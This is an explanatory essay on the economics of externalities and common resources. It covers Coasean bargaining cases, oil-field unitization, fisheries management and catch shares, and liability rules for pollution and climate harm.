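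Anderlini and Felli (2001), in *Transaction Costs and the Robustness of the Coase Theorem*, dropped the condition that bargaining costs nothing and looked at expenses that the parties must pay before they can negotiate. Suppose a deal would gain the doctor and the confectioner £20 between them, and each must first spend £6 on a surveyor. The deal would still leave them £8 better off in total. But if the doctor expects to get only a quarter of the £20, he won't spend £6 to win £5. The confectioner could offer to pay the doctor's surveyor, but they would have to negotiate that too, and preparing for those talks would also cost money. Transaction costs can therefore prevent a deal even when they are smaller than the gain.

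### How real neighbours deal with each other

Private deals seldom leave a public record, so nobody knows how common they are. Among those that Deryugina and colleagues could find, most of the important ones involved a single body acting for many people. When polluters paid, they nearly always did so to avoid a court order. When victims paid, the harm was usually lawful or came from another country. For example, the Netherlands agreed in 1972 to pay 34% of the cost of reducing the salt that a French state-owned potash mine dumped into the Rhine. At one point in the dealings, it recalled its ambassador from France. Deryugina and colleagues think such bargains can supplement regulation and taxes but rarely replace them.

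Beekeeping provided one of the early tests of bargaining. In 1952 the British economist James Meade used orchards and beekeepers as an example of an unpaid benefit. He reasoned that farmers plant too few apple trees because beekeepers don't pay for the blossom that feeds their bees. In 1973 Steven Cheung reported that beekeepers and farmers in Washington State had contracts covering such benefits. Apple growers rented hives to pollinate their trees, and beekeepers paid to put hives beside crops that gave plenty of honey. An apple grower could still have relied on his neighbour's bees, but custom required him to bring in as many hives per acre as the orchards around him.

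Meade chose a poor example, but that doesn't mean smoke is as easy to bargain over as beekeeping. Hives are easy to count and can be moved by lorry, and beekeepers and growers already do business with each other. A factory's neighbours may have nothing to sell it except a promise not to complain about the smoke.

For *Of Coase and Cattle* (1986), Ellickson went to Shasta County, California, to see how real ranchers and farmers behaved. In most of the county, a rancher wasn't liable if his cattle accidentally strayed onto unfenced land. But since 1945 the county government had been able to "close the range" in any area, making ranchers there liable, and it had done so dozens of times. This is the same change of law as in Coase's example.

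As Coase's example implies, the change did not affect the quality of the fences between ranches and farms. But this was because the neighbours ignored the law, not because they bargained around it. Learning and enforcing it would have been more trouble than most disputes over stray cattle were worth. Nearly all of them believed that an owner should keep his animals off other people's grass, regardless of the law. Of 25 landowners Ellickson asked, 21 knew whether their land was open or closed range, but nobody he met in the county had a full working knowledge of the rules. Even the insurance adjusters who settled trespass claims knew little about them.

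A farmer who found a stray cow would phone its owner, who would apologise and collect it. Ranchers sometimes fed other people's cattle for months, at a cost of perhaps $10 to $100 an animal, and almost never asked for the money. One man lost hay worth $300 to $500 to a neighbour's herd, and the neighbour offered to replace it. The man declined, partly because he preferred to have the neighbour in his debt.

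These people also dealt with each other over water, fences and the volunteer fire service, and expected to keep doing so for years. Most had animals of their own that might stray, so the harm was close to a shared loss. Some fishing communities have kept their own rules for similar reasons. The town below the five mills cannot put similar pressure on the owners, because its waste never flows upstream to them.

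### Paying the farmers, and buying the village

The French mineral water company Vittel was in much the same position as the hotel owner in the filter example. Its spring water had to contain less than 4.5 milligrams of nitrate per litre, while French tap water is allowed up to 50. The law also forbade Vittel to treat the water. In the 1980s, the company's owners realised that farmers upstream were putting the spring at risk. The farmers had replaced hay and pasture with maize, and fertiliser from the maize fields was draining into the ground.

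*The Vittel payments for ecosystem services* (Perrot-Maître, 2006) explains that the company had no grounds to sue, because nitrate was still within the legal limit and nobody could trace it to particular farms. Nor could the company lawfully buy up all the farmland and take it out of farming. In 1988 it asked the farmers to convert their land to grass, and they refused. Reaching agreement with all of them took about ten years. The farmers wanted payments based on what clean water was worth to the company, while the company wanted to base them on what the change would cost the farmers. A single farm close to the spring could raise the nitrate level by itself, so its owner had the same kind of power as the tenth factory.

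The final contracts ran for 18 or 30 years. The company cleared farmers' land debts, let them use land it had bought, and paid about €200 per hectare a year for five years. It also paid up to €150,000 per farm for equipment and buildings, and sent workers to spread the compost. In the first seven years it spent €24.25 million, not counting the cost of the local office that ran the programme. By 2004 all 26 farms left in the area had joined, and 92% of the catchment was protected.

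Holding out helped the last farmers less than it would have helped the tenth factory. Deryugina and colleagues report that the farmers' bargaining power fell as their neighbours signed, and an attempt to form a union failed because some preferred to negotiate alone. Presumably the company needed most of the land but could manage without the last few fields. The scheme's reputation also rests on little evidence. BOKU's *PES model case for watershed management* summarises a study which found that 91% of the literature reviewed relied on a single, largely favourable report, and that writers had neglected hard questions about fairness. The number of farms fell from 37 to 26 as smaller farmers retired and sold their land to the company.

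In 2002, American Electric Power bought up Cheshire, Ohio, a village of 221 residents beside its coal-fired power station, after complaints that fly ash was endangering people's health. It paid well above the market price for the houses. Nobody had filed a lawsuit, but the residents' lawyers had threatened one. Several chemical and oil companies had made similar purchases near their own plants, and the Louisiana town of Reveilletown disappeared after one such purchase.

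When a company buys out a village, each purchase reduces the number of victims even if the neighbours don't sell, so the company avoids the problem of the ten factories. It also deals with each seller directly, so the residents don't have to raise money together. A buyout can be the cheapest way to protect people who live next door, which was part of Coase's point. But the power station kept running, so the buyout did nothing for people farther downwind who never received an offer.

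### Oil companies that could not agree

Oil companies drilling into the same field seem much better placed to reach a deal than villagers. They have money, engineers and lawyers, and they share the loss. In the United States, oil has generally belonged to whoever brings it to the surface, so each company drills quickly to get it before its neighbours do. Fast pumping lets out the gas that pushes the oil up, and much of the oil then stays underground for good.

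The remedy, which the industry calls unitization, is to let one company run the whole field and divide the revenue among all the companies there. It is a version of Coase's suggestion that one firm should manage both properties. *The Influence of Private Contractual Failure on Regulation* (Libecap and Wiggins, 1985) cites trade estimates from the 1940s that early unitization could raise recovery from one common type of field to between two and five times what unrestrained drilling would produce. On the Slaughter field in west Texas, the companies could not agree on a single unit and formed 28 separate ones. They then drilled 427 wells along the boundaries, at a cost of about $156 million, just to stop oil moving from one unit to another.

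In a companion paper, the same two economists found that private talks generally failed, mainly because each company knew things about its own land that the others could not check. This is the problem Myerson and Satterthwaite described, but with much more money at stake. The companies had to fix their shares permanently at the start, because after unitization nobody could tell whose land a barrel had come from. A company that thought its land was better than the public estimates therefore had good reason to wait. On another Texas field, engineers' estimates of how porous the rock was differed by 60% to 100%, which helped delay agreement for nine years.

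The number of companies mattered too. Deryugina and colleagues cite a study of oil companies in which groups of four or five could make a private agreement, groups of ten to twelve could agree only to ask the state to step in, and larger groups could not agree on anything.

The rules for forming a unit made a large difference:

| Place | Rule for forming a unit | Share of 1975 oil output from fully unitized fields |
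|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (mostly federal land) | Usually before drilling, by majority | 82% |
| Oklahoma | After drilling, when owners of 63% of the land agree | 38% |
| Texas | After drilling, only if everyone agrees | 20% |

Before drilling, nobody knows whose land is best, so companies can accept a simple division by acreage. On older federal fields, where companies had drilled first, talks broke down just as they did in Texas. Oklahoma's rule forced holdouts to join, and in about half of a sample of 261 fields there, at least one owner never agreed. After adjusting for differences in the fields' size and age, Libecap and Wiggins still put Wyoming's 1975 share 59 percentage points above that of Texas, and Oklahoma's 14 points above it.

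Texas could have copied either rule, but small companies there used their political influence to oppose laws that would have forced them into units. They had permits to drill more wells per acre than large companies, which let them draw oil from under their neighbours' land, and they would have joined a unit only if it preserved that advantage. In Wyoming, the federal government owned most of the oil land and received a share of the revenue, so it had its own reason to want the fields unitized.

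## Why were fisheries emptied, and what restored some of them?

Boats that share a fish stock are in much the same position as the companies that drilled into one Texas oil field, because each does better by taking what it can before the others do. But unlike oil, fish breed, so a fleet that takes too much this year also leaves fewer fish to catch later.

As Gordon argued in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* (1954), most of what people call depletion or overexploitation occurs because the sea yields no economic rent, which is the income left after paying for boats, fuel and labour. An owner would limit fishing to protect that income, but nobody owns the sea, so more boats come until the income is gone.

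Suppose a boat costs 20 a year to run and brings in fish worth 100 − E, where E is the number of boats. A sole owner of the fishery would earn E × (80 − E), which is largest with 40 boats. Each boat then brings in 60, and the owner makes 1,600. Another boat would earn 39 after costs but reduce the earnings of the other 40 boats by 1 each, or 40 in total, so the owner doesn't add it.

If four independent fleets share the fishery, each owner counts only the losses to his own boats. The arithmetic is the same as for four firms competing on quantity, and each owner settles on 16 boats. The 64 boats bring in 36 each, and the fleets earn a total of 1,024 after costs. Under open access, anyone may enter and fish without limit, so newcomers arrive as long as a boat brings in more than it costs. They stop at 80 boats, when each brings in 20, which only covers its cost.

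The formula 100 − E reflects the way fish breed. Frank and Oremus (2025), in *Regulating Biological Resources*, use a standard model in which a stock of size N grows each year by

rN(1 − N/K)

K is the stock the sea would hold if nobody fished, and r is how fast the fish multiply when they have plenty of room. The stock adds the most fish per year at half of K, because a smaller stock has fewer parents and a larger one has less spare food. Extra boats reduce the stock until a year's growth just replaces the catch. Each boat's catch is proportional to the number of fish left, so if 40 boats reduce the stock to 60% of K, each catches 60 instead of the 100 it would catch from a full stock.

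| | Boats | Stock, as share of unfished size | Value of yearly catch | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sole owner | 40 | 60% | 2,400 | 1,600 |
| Largest lasting catch | 50 | 50% | 2,500 | 1,500 |
| Four fleets | 64 | 36% | 2,304 | 1,024 |
| Open access | 80 | 20% | 1,600 | 0 |

Under open access, the fishery uses twice as many boats as it would under a sole owner and lands a third less fish. Restraint in this fishery eventually gives buyers more fish, whereas a cartel of paper mills leaves its customers with less paper.

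The damage takes time to show. If 80 boats arrive while the stock is still at 60%, each brings in 60 at first, and together they earn profits at a rate of 3,200 a year, twice what the sole owner made. Their revenue falls only as the stock shrinks. By then the owners have bought the boats and may still owe money on them.

### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's villages

Most people know this argument from the ecologist Garrett Hardin. In *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), which was mainly about population growth, he imagined a "pasture open to all", where each herdsman keeps adding cattle because he gets the whole gain from another animal and bears only part of the harm from overgrazing. Others had described the problem earlier. Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) note that Hardin credited William Forster Lloyd, who lectured in the 1830s, but did not mention Gordon. Karpoff (2021) objects that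 Hardin blamed free will in a crowded world and so proposed coercion, although Gordon and others had already blamed missing property rights.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom raised a different objection, that many real commons had members and rules, while Hardin's pasture had neither. Her paper *Reformulating the Commons* describes a common-pool resource as one that many people can use at once, where it is hard to keep anyone out and each person's take leaves less for the rest. These are properties of the pasture or the fish, but the people around the resource determine whether anyone may use it without limit. Hardin later accepted that he should have written about the "unmanaged" commons.

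In her 1990 book *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom described the Swiss village of Törbel, whose people have shared alpine pastures for centuries. Under a rule from 1517, no citizen may send more cows up the mountain in summer than he can feed through the winter. A man's hay limits his herd, and his neighbours can easily check that he obeys the rule. The cattle owners vote on the rules, and the official who fines offenders keeps half of each fine, so he has a reason to look for them.

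Törbel illustrates most of the eight features that Ostrom found in commons that lasted:

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions.
3. Most users can take part in changing the rules.
4. The people who watch for cheating are users or answer to them.
5. Penalties start small and grow with repeated offences.
6. Users have a cheap way to settle disputes.
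7. The government lets them make their own rules.
8. Where the resource is large, small groups work within bigger ones.

Fishermen can come up with rules that a ministry probably wouldn't think of. At Alanya, on the Turkish coast, about 100 fishermen had fought over the best places to set their nets. In the 1970s they listed the places, spaced them so that one net wouldn't block the next, and drew lots for them each September. Each boat moved one place east every day until January, then one place west, so everyone got a turn at the best spots. The fishermen enforced the rules themselves, since whoever had a turn at a spot would be there to see off an intruder. But the rules did not limit the total catch or the number of fishermen, and Ostrom counted Alanya among the fragile cases.

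She chose many of her cases because they had survived, which might make self-rule look easier than it is. But she also compared them with commons that had failed. In 2010, Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 later studies and found the principles well supported.

Laboratory experiments give some idea of which features matter most. In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) had groups of eight divide tokens between a safe investment and a shared one that paid less as the group put more into it. Researchers now give this kind of game to AI agents too. In the harder of two versions, people who could not talk earned 21% of the maximum possible return from the shared investment. One conversation raised this to 55%, and a conversation before every round raised it to 73%, although nothing forced them to keep their promises.

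Fines did little good when people couldn't talk to each other. Letting people pay a small fee to fine someone else raised the yield to 37%, but only 9% was left after subtracting the fees and fines. Groups that talked and then chose their own system of fines did best, with a yield of 93%, or 90% after subtracting the system's costs. This is much better than standard theory predicts for people who can't make binding contracts, but everyone who lost from the overuse was in the room and could speak.

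### How Newfoundland lost its cod under a quota

People had fished for cod off Newfoundland for more than four centuries when foreign factory trawlers arrived in the 1950s. In 1968 the catch of northern cod, the main stock, reached about 800,000 tonnes, more than twice the usual catch. Within ten years it had fallen by about four-fifths. The fishery was close to Gordon's open access until 1977, when Canada claimed control of the sea out to 200 miles and sent most of the foreign ships away.

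The Canadian government then set a quota each year, intending to take roughly a fifth of the fish. Its scientists greatly overestimated the number of cod. They relied partly on how much trawlers caught per hour, which stayed high because cod gather in dense shoals even when few are left, and skippers could find the shoals with sonar. Inshore fishermen, who waited for the cod to reach the coast, reported fewer and smaller fish during the 1980s, but the scientists gave these reports less weight.

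A government that overestimates a fish stock can deplete it within a few years. Suppose a stock of 500,000 tonnes grows by a fifth each year, and the government wants to take only that growth. If it believes there are a million tonnes, it sets a quota of 200,000. If the quota stays the same, 400,000 tonnes are left after one year, 280,000 after two and 136,000 after three. In the fourth year there aren't enough fish to fill the quota.

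By 1989 the scientists had seen their mistake and advised a quota of 125,000 tonnes, less than half the previous year's. Ministers feared job losses and set it at 235,000. In July 1992 the government closed the fishery, and about 30,000 people lost their jobs. Unusually cold water may have killed some of the cod, though scientists disagree about how much it mattered. Canada did not declare the moratorium over until 2024, when it allowed a catch of 18,000 tonnes.

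Rivalry between boats can't explain this collapse on its own, because the big trawler companies had held fixed shares of the quota since the early 1980s and had little to gain from racing each other. The quota itself was too high. Rivalry probably still made things worse, because the trawler companies, the inshore fleet and the processing plants all wanted more fish, and a minister who cut the quota would have upset all of them.

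### What happened when a law forced quotas down

In 1996 the United States Congress took some of that choice away from officials. Officials must now reduce fishing when a stock falls below a threshold, often half the size that gives the largest sustainable catch, until the stock recovers, within ten years where biology allows. In the worked example, the threshold would be 25% of the unfished stock. Open access would trigger the law because it leaves the stock at 20%, but four competing fleets would not, because they leave it at 36%.

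Frank and Oremus tested the law's effect by comparing depleted American stocks with similar ones in the European Union, which adopted comparable rules only in 2013. The American stocks grew by 52% relative to the European ones. Before 1996, depleted American stocks had kept shrinking after they crossed the threshold. Catches and revenue eventually returned to their earlier levels or exceeded them. By 2020, 47 stocks had recovered fully.

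Frank and Oremus estimate that at least 69% of the rebuilt stocks were worth more with the law than without it, even after subtracting the income that fishermen gave up while the stocks recovered. For some of the others, the wait may have cost more than the recovery was worth. Recovery was weaker where boats exceeded their limits, as they often did in New England. Some crews moved to healthier stocks nearby, and American seafood imports rose, so part of the fishing may have shifted to other countries, the same kind of leakage that can weaken a pollution tax.

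### Ending the race to fish

A quota for a whole fleet protects the fish if it is set correctly and the boats obey it, but each skipper still races to catch fish before the others use up the quota. According to Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith in *Slowing the race to fish*, owners buy bigger and faster boats than they need, crews go out in dangerous weather, and so much fish arrives at once that much of it ends up frozen or canned. By the early 1990s Alaska's halibut boats had to catch most of their year's fish in two or three openings of about 24 hours each.

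The economist Francis Christy proposed in the 1970s that governments divide the quota among individuals. Each portion is now called a catch share, and one that can be sold works much like a tradable permit. A skipper with 1% of a 10,000-tonne quota can land his 100 tonnes whenever the weather and the price are good, and a faster boat won't entitle him to more. When Alaska introduced shares for halibut in 1995, the season grew to about eight months.

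Birkenbach and colleagues matched 39 American fisheries that had adopted catch shares with similar ones that had not. On average, catch shares lengthened the season, as economists had long assumed without much testing. The season shortened in a few fisheries, mostly those for cheaper fish that boats catch along with other species.

Slowing the race doesn't automatically save the fish. If the skipper with a 1% share leaves a ton of fish to breed, the other holders get 99% of the benefit. He may also throw small fish back dead to save his allowance for bigger ones, because the quota usually counts only what he lands. But he can sell his share, and its price depends on future catches, so he and the other holders have a reason to support a sensible total, even if it means catching less this year.

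The best-known evidence that catch shares save fish comes from *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (2008). Costello, Gaines and Lynham examined 11,135 fisheries between 1950 and 2003, of which 121 had catch shares by the end. They counted a fishery as collapsed if its catch was below a tenth of its past record. About 27% of all fisheries were in collapse in 2003, but the rate among those with catch shares was roughly half the rate among the rest.

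Well-run fisheries may be more likely to adopt catch shares. Iceland, New Zealand, Australia and Alaska have many of them, and all might have looked after their fish anyway. Costello and colleagues therefore compared fisheries only within regions or groups of species that had some catch shares, matched similar fisheries, and followed individual ones over time. They still found that catch shares helped. The proportion of collapsed fisheries rose by about half a percentage point a year in fisheries without them, and catch shares roughly cancelled that rise.

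Isaksen and Richter (2019), in *Tragedy, property rights, and the commons*, addressed the same objection with other methods and also found that property rights made collapse less likely. The effect was larger for valuable species, for fast-breeding species, and where owners could sell their rights and trust the law to protect those rights.

Catches are a poor measure of how many fish are left, though, since they also fall when a government cuts the quota to let a stock recover. Melnychuk, Essington and colleagues (2012), in *Can catch share fisheries better track management targets?*, used scientists' estimates for 345 stocks instead:

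| How the government controlled fishing | Share of stocks overexploited |
|---|---|
| Limits on boats, gear or days at sea | 41% |
| A quota for the whole fleet | 13% |
| A quota divided into catch shares | 9% |

Most of the difference comes from having a quota at all, as the economist Daniel Bromley had suspected. Catch shares kept catches closer to the quota from year to year, but Melnychuk and colleagues found no sign that fish stocks were larger under catch shares. Region mattered more than anything else they measured, so the gap between 41% and 13% may partly reflect better government. On this evidence, a sound limit on the total catch protects the fish, and dividing that limit into shares mainly stops fishermen from wasting money and lives racing to catch them. Shares may also make a sound limit easier to keep, because they give the industry a reason to defend it.

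### Fish stocks and subsidies in 2026

In its latest report, from June 2026, the United Nations Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) classes 37.6% of the world's assessed fish stocks as overfished. The share that is not overfished, 62.4%, is a new low, according to Mongabay's *Aquatic animal and terrestrial meat trades now almost on par* (2026). World Fishing reported that the share was 64.5% in the FAO's 2025 review.

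Some of the drop may come from the way the FAO counts stocks. It used to assess about 500 and now assesses 2,665, mostly because it has split up groups it once treated as one. MSC, which certifies seafood, also says in *Five takeaways from the FAO SOFIA report 2026* (2026) that the figures partly reflect the FAO's method but fit the long-term trend.

The world is not running out of fish, however. Boats have caught between 86 and 94 million tonnes a year since the late 1980s, and 72.6% of the assessed catch comes from stocks that the FAO considers sustainable. Large, valuable stocks such as tuna tend to be in better shape because their fisheries earn enough to pay for surveys and inspectors. Manuel Barange, who directs the FAO's fisheries division, told Mongabay that providing these for cheap fish such as Senegalese sardinella would be "financially crippling". He regards poor management as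 a bigger problem than illegal fishing.

Many governments also pay people to fish more. In the worked example, suppose a government covers half the cost of every boat. Under open access, the fleet grows from 80 boats to 90, the stock falls from 20% of its unfished size to 10%, and the yearly catch falls from 1,600 to 900. The boat owners still earn nothing beyond their costs, and taxpayers have spent 900. With a firm limit on boats, the same money would have made the owners richer without adding any fishing.

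The OECD's *Government support for fisheries should be redirected* (2025) makes the same distinction. It counts $10.7 billion a year of support in 41 countries and territories, and finds that 65% of this support risks encouraging overfishing where management is weak. China pays over a third of the total. *Updated estimates and analysis of global fisheries subsidies* uses a broader count and estimates about $35 billion for 2018.

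A government acting alone to stop subsidising its fleet may leave more fish for foreign boats, so governments are in a similar position to Gordon's four fleets. In 2022, after two decades of talks, members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreed to ban subsidies for illegal fishing, for most fishing of overfished stocks and for fishing on the unregulated high seas. The deal took effect on 15 September 2025, when two-thirds of members had accepted it, according to the WTO's *Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies*. A committee first reviewed members' reports under the deal in October 2026, and the WTO's *Members review 34 notifications, share experiences at Fisheries Subsidies Committee* (2026) says that only 28 members had reported anything.

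The agreement doesn't cover the subsidies that enlarge fleets most, such as money for fuel and new boats. Trade β Blog's *Chair calls for WTO fish subsidy talks to be more concrete, detailed* (2026) reports that full negotiations on these should restart in 2027. If members can't agree by 15 September 2029, the 2022 agreement will lapse. The 42 members that have not ratified it take almost a fifth of the world's sea catch, and they include Indonesia, the second-largest fishing nation.

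### People and animals without a share

Self-rule and property rights can remedy the overuse of a shared resource because the people who limit their use also benefit from doing so. They do much less for anyone who is harmed by the use but has neither a vote nor a quota. Ostrom's first principle, that it must be clear who may use the resource, requires excluding some people. Törbel's rules, for example, barred a stranger who bought land in the village from using the common pasture.

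Crews often don't share in the gains from restricting access. In the worked example, moving from open access to a sole owner removes 40 of the 80 boats. The people who worked on them lose little if they can find equally good jobs elsewhere, but could lose up to 800 a year between them if the town has no other work. The owner's new profit of 1,600 would cover that loss twice over, but he has no duty to share it. Birkenbach and colleagues acknowledge that some of the savings from catch shares come from such consolidation, which may not help the wider community.

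Who benefits depends largely on who gets the shares at the start. Iceland gave them free to the owners of boats that had been fishing in the early 1980s, and later entrants had to buy or rent quota from them. In 2007 the United Nations Human Rights Committee found that this discriminated against two fishermen who had no quota. In Alaska, the authorities set aside part of the Bering Sea catch from 1992 for coastal villages, most of which had little part in the industrial fishery. The villages' organisations lease out their portion or fish it themselves, and spend the income locally. Holding a share lets the villagers benefit without private owners having to become more generous.

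Later generations can't hold shares, but the resale value of fishing rights partly protects their interests, because an owner who leaves a healthy stock can sell his rights for more. This works less well for fish that breed slowly. Suppose a stock worth $1 million grows by 2% a year, and a bank pays 5%. Leaving the fish in the sea earns the owner $20,000 a year, while catching them all and banking the money earns $50,000. Even an owner whose rights are perfectly secure then has a reason to catch them all. Costello and colleagues regard such cases as rare in practice, and catching the last few fish usually costs too much to be worthwhile.

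Other species have still less protection, since a quota for tuna doesn't limit how many dolphins the boats kill. Melnychuk and colleagues cite a review which found that catch shares generally helped the targeted fish but had mixed effects on the rest of the ecosystem.

In the eastern Pacific, tuna swim beneath dolphins, so crews set their nets around the dolphins to catch the tuna. This killed more than 100,000 dolphins in 1986. American law already limited American boats, and in 1990 the big American canners stopped buying tuna caught this way. From 1993 an agreement between governments gave each large boat its own yearly limit on dolphin deaths and put an observer on board to count them. Fewer than 4,000 dolphins died that year. Skippers had known for decades how to back up the boat so that the edge of the net sinks and the dolphins can swim out. The limit gave each skipper a reason to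 do it carefully every time, since a boat that reached its limit had to stop setting nets around dolphins.

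## Who is liable when no single firm made the difference?

An observer on a tuna boat can count the dolphins that one crew kills, but waste from several plants mixes in the water. A judge who wants the polluters to pay therefore has to decide what each of them caused. Judges usually start by asking whether the harm would have happened without the defendant, which lawyers call the but-for test.

Suppose a lake can absorb 100 tons of waste a year, but anything more kills the fish and costs a village on the shore $900,000. Three plants release 40 tons each, or 120 together. If any one of them had released nothing, the total would have been 80 and the fish would have lived, so each owner caused the loss. Now a fourth plant opens and releases another 40 tons, bringing the total to 160. If any one of the four had released nothing, the total would still have been 120 and the fish would still have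 died, so a judge who applied the test strictly would have to clear all four owners.

The test also gives the owners bad incentives. Suppose each could filter his waste for $100,000 a year. Two of them should do so, since that would save the village $900,000. But when all four pollute, none owes anything, so none gains by stopping. If only three were polluting, the fourth could remove his filter, save $100,000, and free the others from liability as well.

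Splitting the bill among everyone who polluted works much better. Each of the four owners then owes $225,000 and can avoid it by spending $100,000. Once one stops, the other three owe $300,000 each, so another has good reason to stop. When a second owner stops, that leaves 80 tons in the lake, and nobody owes anything. Each owner may wait for someone else to stop first, but they can't all gain by waiting. Judges have needed a reason to make someone pay for harm that would have happened without them.

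### Two hunters and seven plants

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired at a quail at about the same time, in the direction of a third member of their party. A pellet from one of the guns hit him in the eye, but nobody could show which gun it came from. The Supreme Court of California held both men liable for the whole injury, though either could have avoided liability by proving that the pellet wasn't his. The court reasoned that both had been careless, and that if the victim had to prove which of them hit him, both might escape liability and he would get nothing.

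One of those hunters had not caused the eye injury, but with smoke, every firm may have done some of the damage. In *Michie v. Great Lakes Steel Division* (1974), 37 people in Ontario sued three companies that ran seven plants across the Detroit River, without alleging a conspiracy. The companies argued that each should be liable only for its own share of the harm, but the plaintiffs had no way to work out those shares.

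The Sixth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, held that if a judge or jury could not reasonably divide the harm, each company could be liable for all of it, a rule called joint and several liability. The families could not collect twice, and a company that paid could recover part of the money from the others. The companies had appealed before the trial, so nobody had yet proved that their smoke hurt anyone. But the ruling shifted the burden of showing who caused which harm from the victims to the companies. To show what could happen otherwise, the judges recalled an earlier Michigan case in which a car had thrown a pedestrian into the path of a streetcar. His widow lost because she couldn't show which of the two had killed him.

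Those rulings deal with missing evidence. In the lake example we know exactly what each plant released, and the problem is the but-for test itself. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars that publishes summaries of US law, addressed this problem in 2010. In its example, three people carelessly lean on a parked car at the same moment and push it off a mountain, though any two would have been enough. The institute counts each person as a cause, and the same reasoning would cover all four plants.

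### Pills from 200 companies

Between 1941 and 1971, American companies sold a drug called DES to prevent miscarriages. It could cause cancer in the daughters of women who took it, but only after ten years or more, when few families could find out which company's pills the mother had taken. About 200 companies had made the drug from the same formula. Judith Sindell sued several of them, but the rule from the hunting case didn't fit, because the company that harmed her might not have been in court.

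The Supreme Court of California let her case go ahead in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). If she sued companies that had together sold a substantial share of the drug, each would owe a part of her damages equal to its share of the market, unless it proved that it hadn't made the pills that injured her. One company had already left the case by showing that it began making DES only after she was born.

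Justice Richardson, dissenting, objected that a company might have to pay even though it very probably had nothing to do with the plaintiff's illness. That is true of any single verdict, but the errors roughly cancel over many cases. Suppose a company sold a fifth of the pills, and 1,000 women each win $100,000. Its share of each award is $20,000, or $20 million in all, which is what it would have owed if the 200 women harmed by its own pills had been able to prove it. So even if nobody learns which women it harmed, the company has about the right incentive to test its drug.

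In 1989, New York's highest court took this reasoning further and made a company pay its national market share even if it could prove that it had not made the plaintiff's pills. California excuses a company that can prove this. Its highest court confirmed in 1988 that each company owed only its own share, so a victim gets nothing for the shares of companies that have closed.

Dividing liability by market share is fair only when every unit sold is equally dangerous. Two mills may sell the same amount of paper even if only one has a filter, so for pollution, share of emissions would be a better basis where measurements exist.

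### A house in Peru and a German power company

Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer and mountain guide, part-owns a house in the Peruvian city of Huaraz, below a glacial lake. In 2015 he sued RWE, a German power company, because he feared that melting ice would make the lake burst its banks. He wanted RWE to pay 0.47% of the cost of protecting his property, which matched his estimate at the time of the company's share of the world's emissions.

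A court in Essen dismissed the claim in 2016, reasoning that the supposed danger of a flood would still exist without RWE's emissions. The appeal court, Oberlandesgericht Hamm (2025), asked instead whether the danger would have been as great. On the facts Lliuya alleged, every fraction of a degree melts more ice, so the danger would have been smaller without RWE. The judges kept the but-for test and applied it to the size of the danger. This works for any harm that grows with each ton, but it wouldn't help the village by the lake, where the fish die at 120 tons as well as at 160.

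This reasoning alone would make every driver liable for climate change, so the Hamm judges also required a contribution that is large compared with other people's. They used a figure of 0.38% for RWE's share of industrial carbon dioxide emissions. That placed RWE 23rd on a list of the 81 biggest emitters, with just over a tenth of the largest emitter's share. One person's emissions are too small to create any liability, according to the court's press release, translated in EAPIL's *The Regional Court of Hamm Rules on Saul Luciano Lliuya v. RWE* (2025). *Haftung für globale Emissionen* (2025), from the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), explains that RWE could not rely on its permits as a defence either.

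Lliuya still lost. The court's experts put the chance of floodwater reaching his house within 30 years at about 1%, and expected it to be only a few centimetres deep. In *Success Without Victory* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), Paul Grimm and Jan-Erik Schirmer object that the experts left out rockfalls and estimated future ice falls from past ones without allowing for further warming. These criticisms of the 1% figure are serious, but a higher chance of a few centimetres of water might not have changed the result.

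The court assumed Lliuya's account of causation was true and heard evidence only about the danger to his house, so nobody has yet proved in court how much RWE's emissions added to that danger. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *A German Court Goes Green* (2025), points out that the reasoning on liability is not binding. Appeal courts in Munich and Stuttgart had rejected other climate claims because the companies had broken no law. In March 2026 Germany's highest civil court held, in a suit to stop a carmaker selling cars with combustion engines, that individual companies have no binding emission budgets of their own (Bundesgerichtshof, *Unterlassungsansprüche gegen einen Automobilhersteller* (2026)). That suit was about future sales, so the ruling probably leaves open whether a big emitter must help pay for damage.

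Many American plaintiffs rely partly on what oil companies told the public. Multnomah County (2026), in Oregon, claims more than $51 billion from fossil fuel companies and trade groups for harms such as the 2021 heatwave, alleging that they hid what they knew about climate change. On 2 November a judge rejected all but one of more than 20 motions to dismiss the case. Yoder (2026), *As climate lawsuits advance, the oil industry enters 'panic mode'*, reports that scores of similar suits are moving towards trial. But the US Supreme Court is scheduled to hear a case from Boulder, Colorado, on 5 October 2026. The main question, according to Ballotpedia's *Suncor Energy Inc. v. County Commissioners of Boulder County*, is whether federal law rules out such claims under state law. If the court decides that it does, most of the American suits could end before a jury decides which companies caused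 which harms.

### Firms that cannot pay

Suppose a judge holds all four plants liable for the dead fish, but two of the owners are bankrupt. Who bears their share depends on the rule:

| Rule | Each solvent owner pays | The village receives |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test, applied strictly | Nothing | Nothing |
| Each owner pays his own share | $225,000 | $450,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $450,000 | $900,000 |

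The United States has used joint and several liability on a large scale to clean up abandoned hazardous waste. Under a 1980 law usually called Superfund, a company may have to clean up a dump it used decades earlier, even if the company was not careless. The law doesn't mention joint and several liability, but from 1983 judges imposed it unless a company could show a reasonable way to divide the harm.

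In 2009 the Supreme Court accepted a fairly rough way of dividing the cost of a cleanup. A chemical distributor in Arvin, California, had polluted its own land and a plot it leased from two railways, then gone out of business. The trial judge noted that the railways' plot made up 19% of the site, that the lease covered 45% of the distributor's time there, and that the chemicals spilled on the plot accounted for two-thirds of the contamination. He multiplied these to get about 6%, raised the result by half to allow for error, and charged the railways 9% of the cost, which left taxpayers to cover most of the rest.

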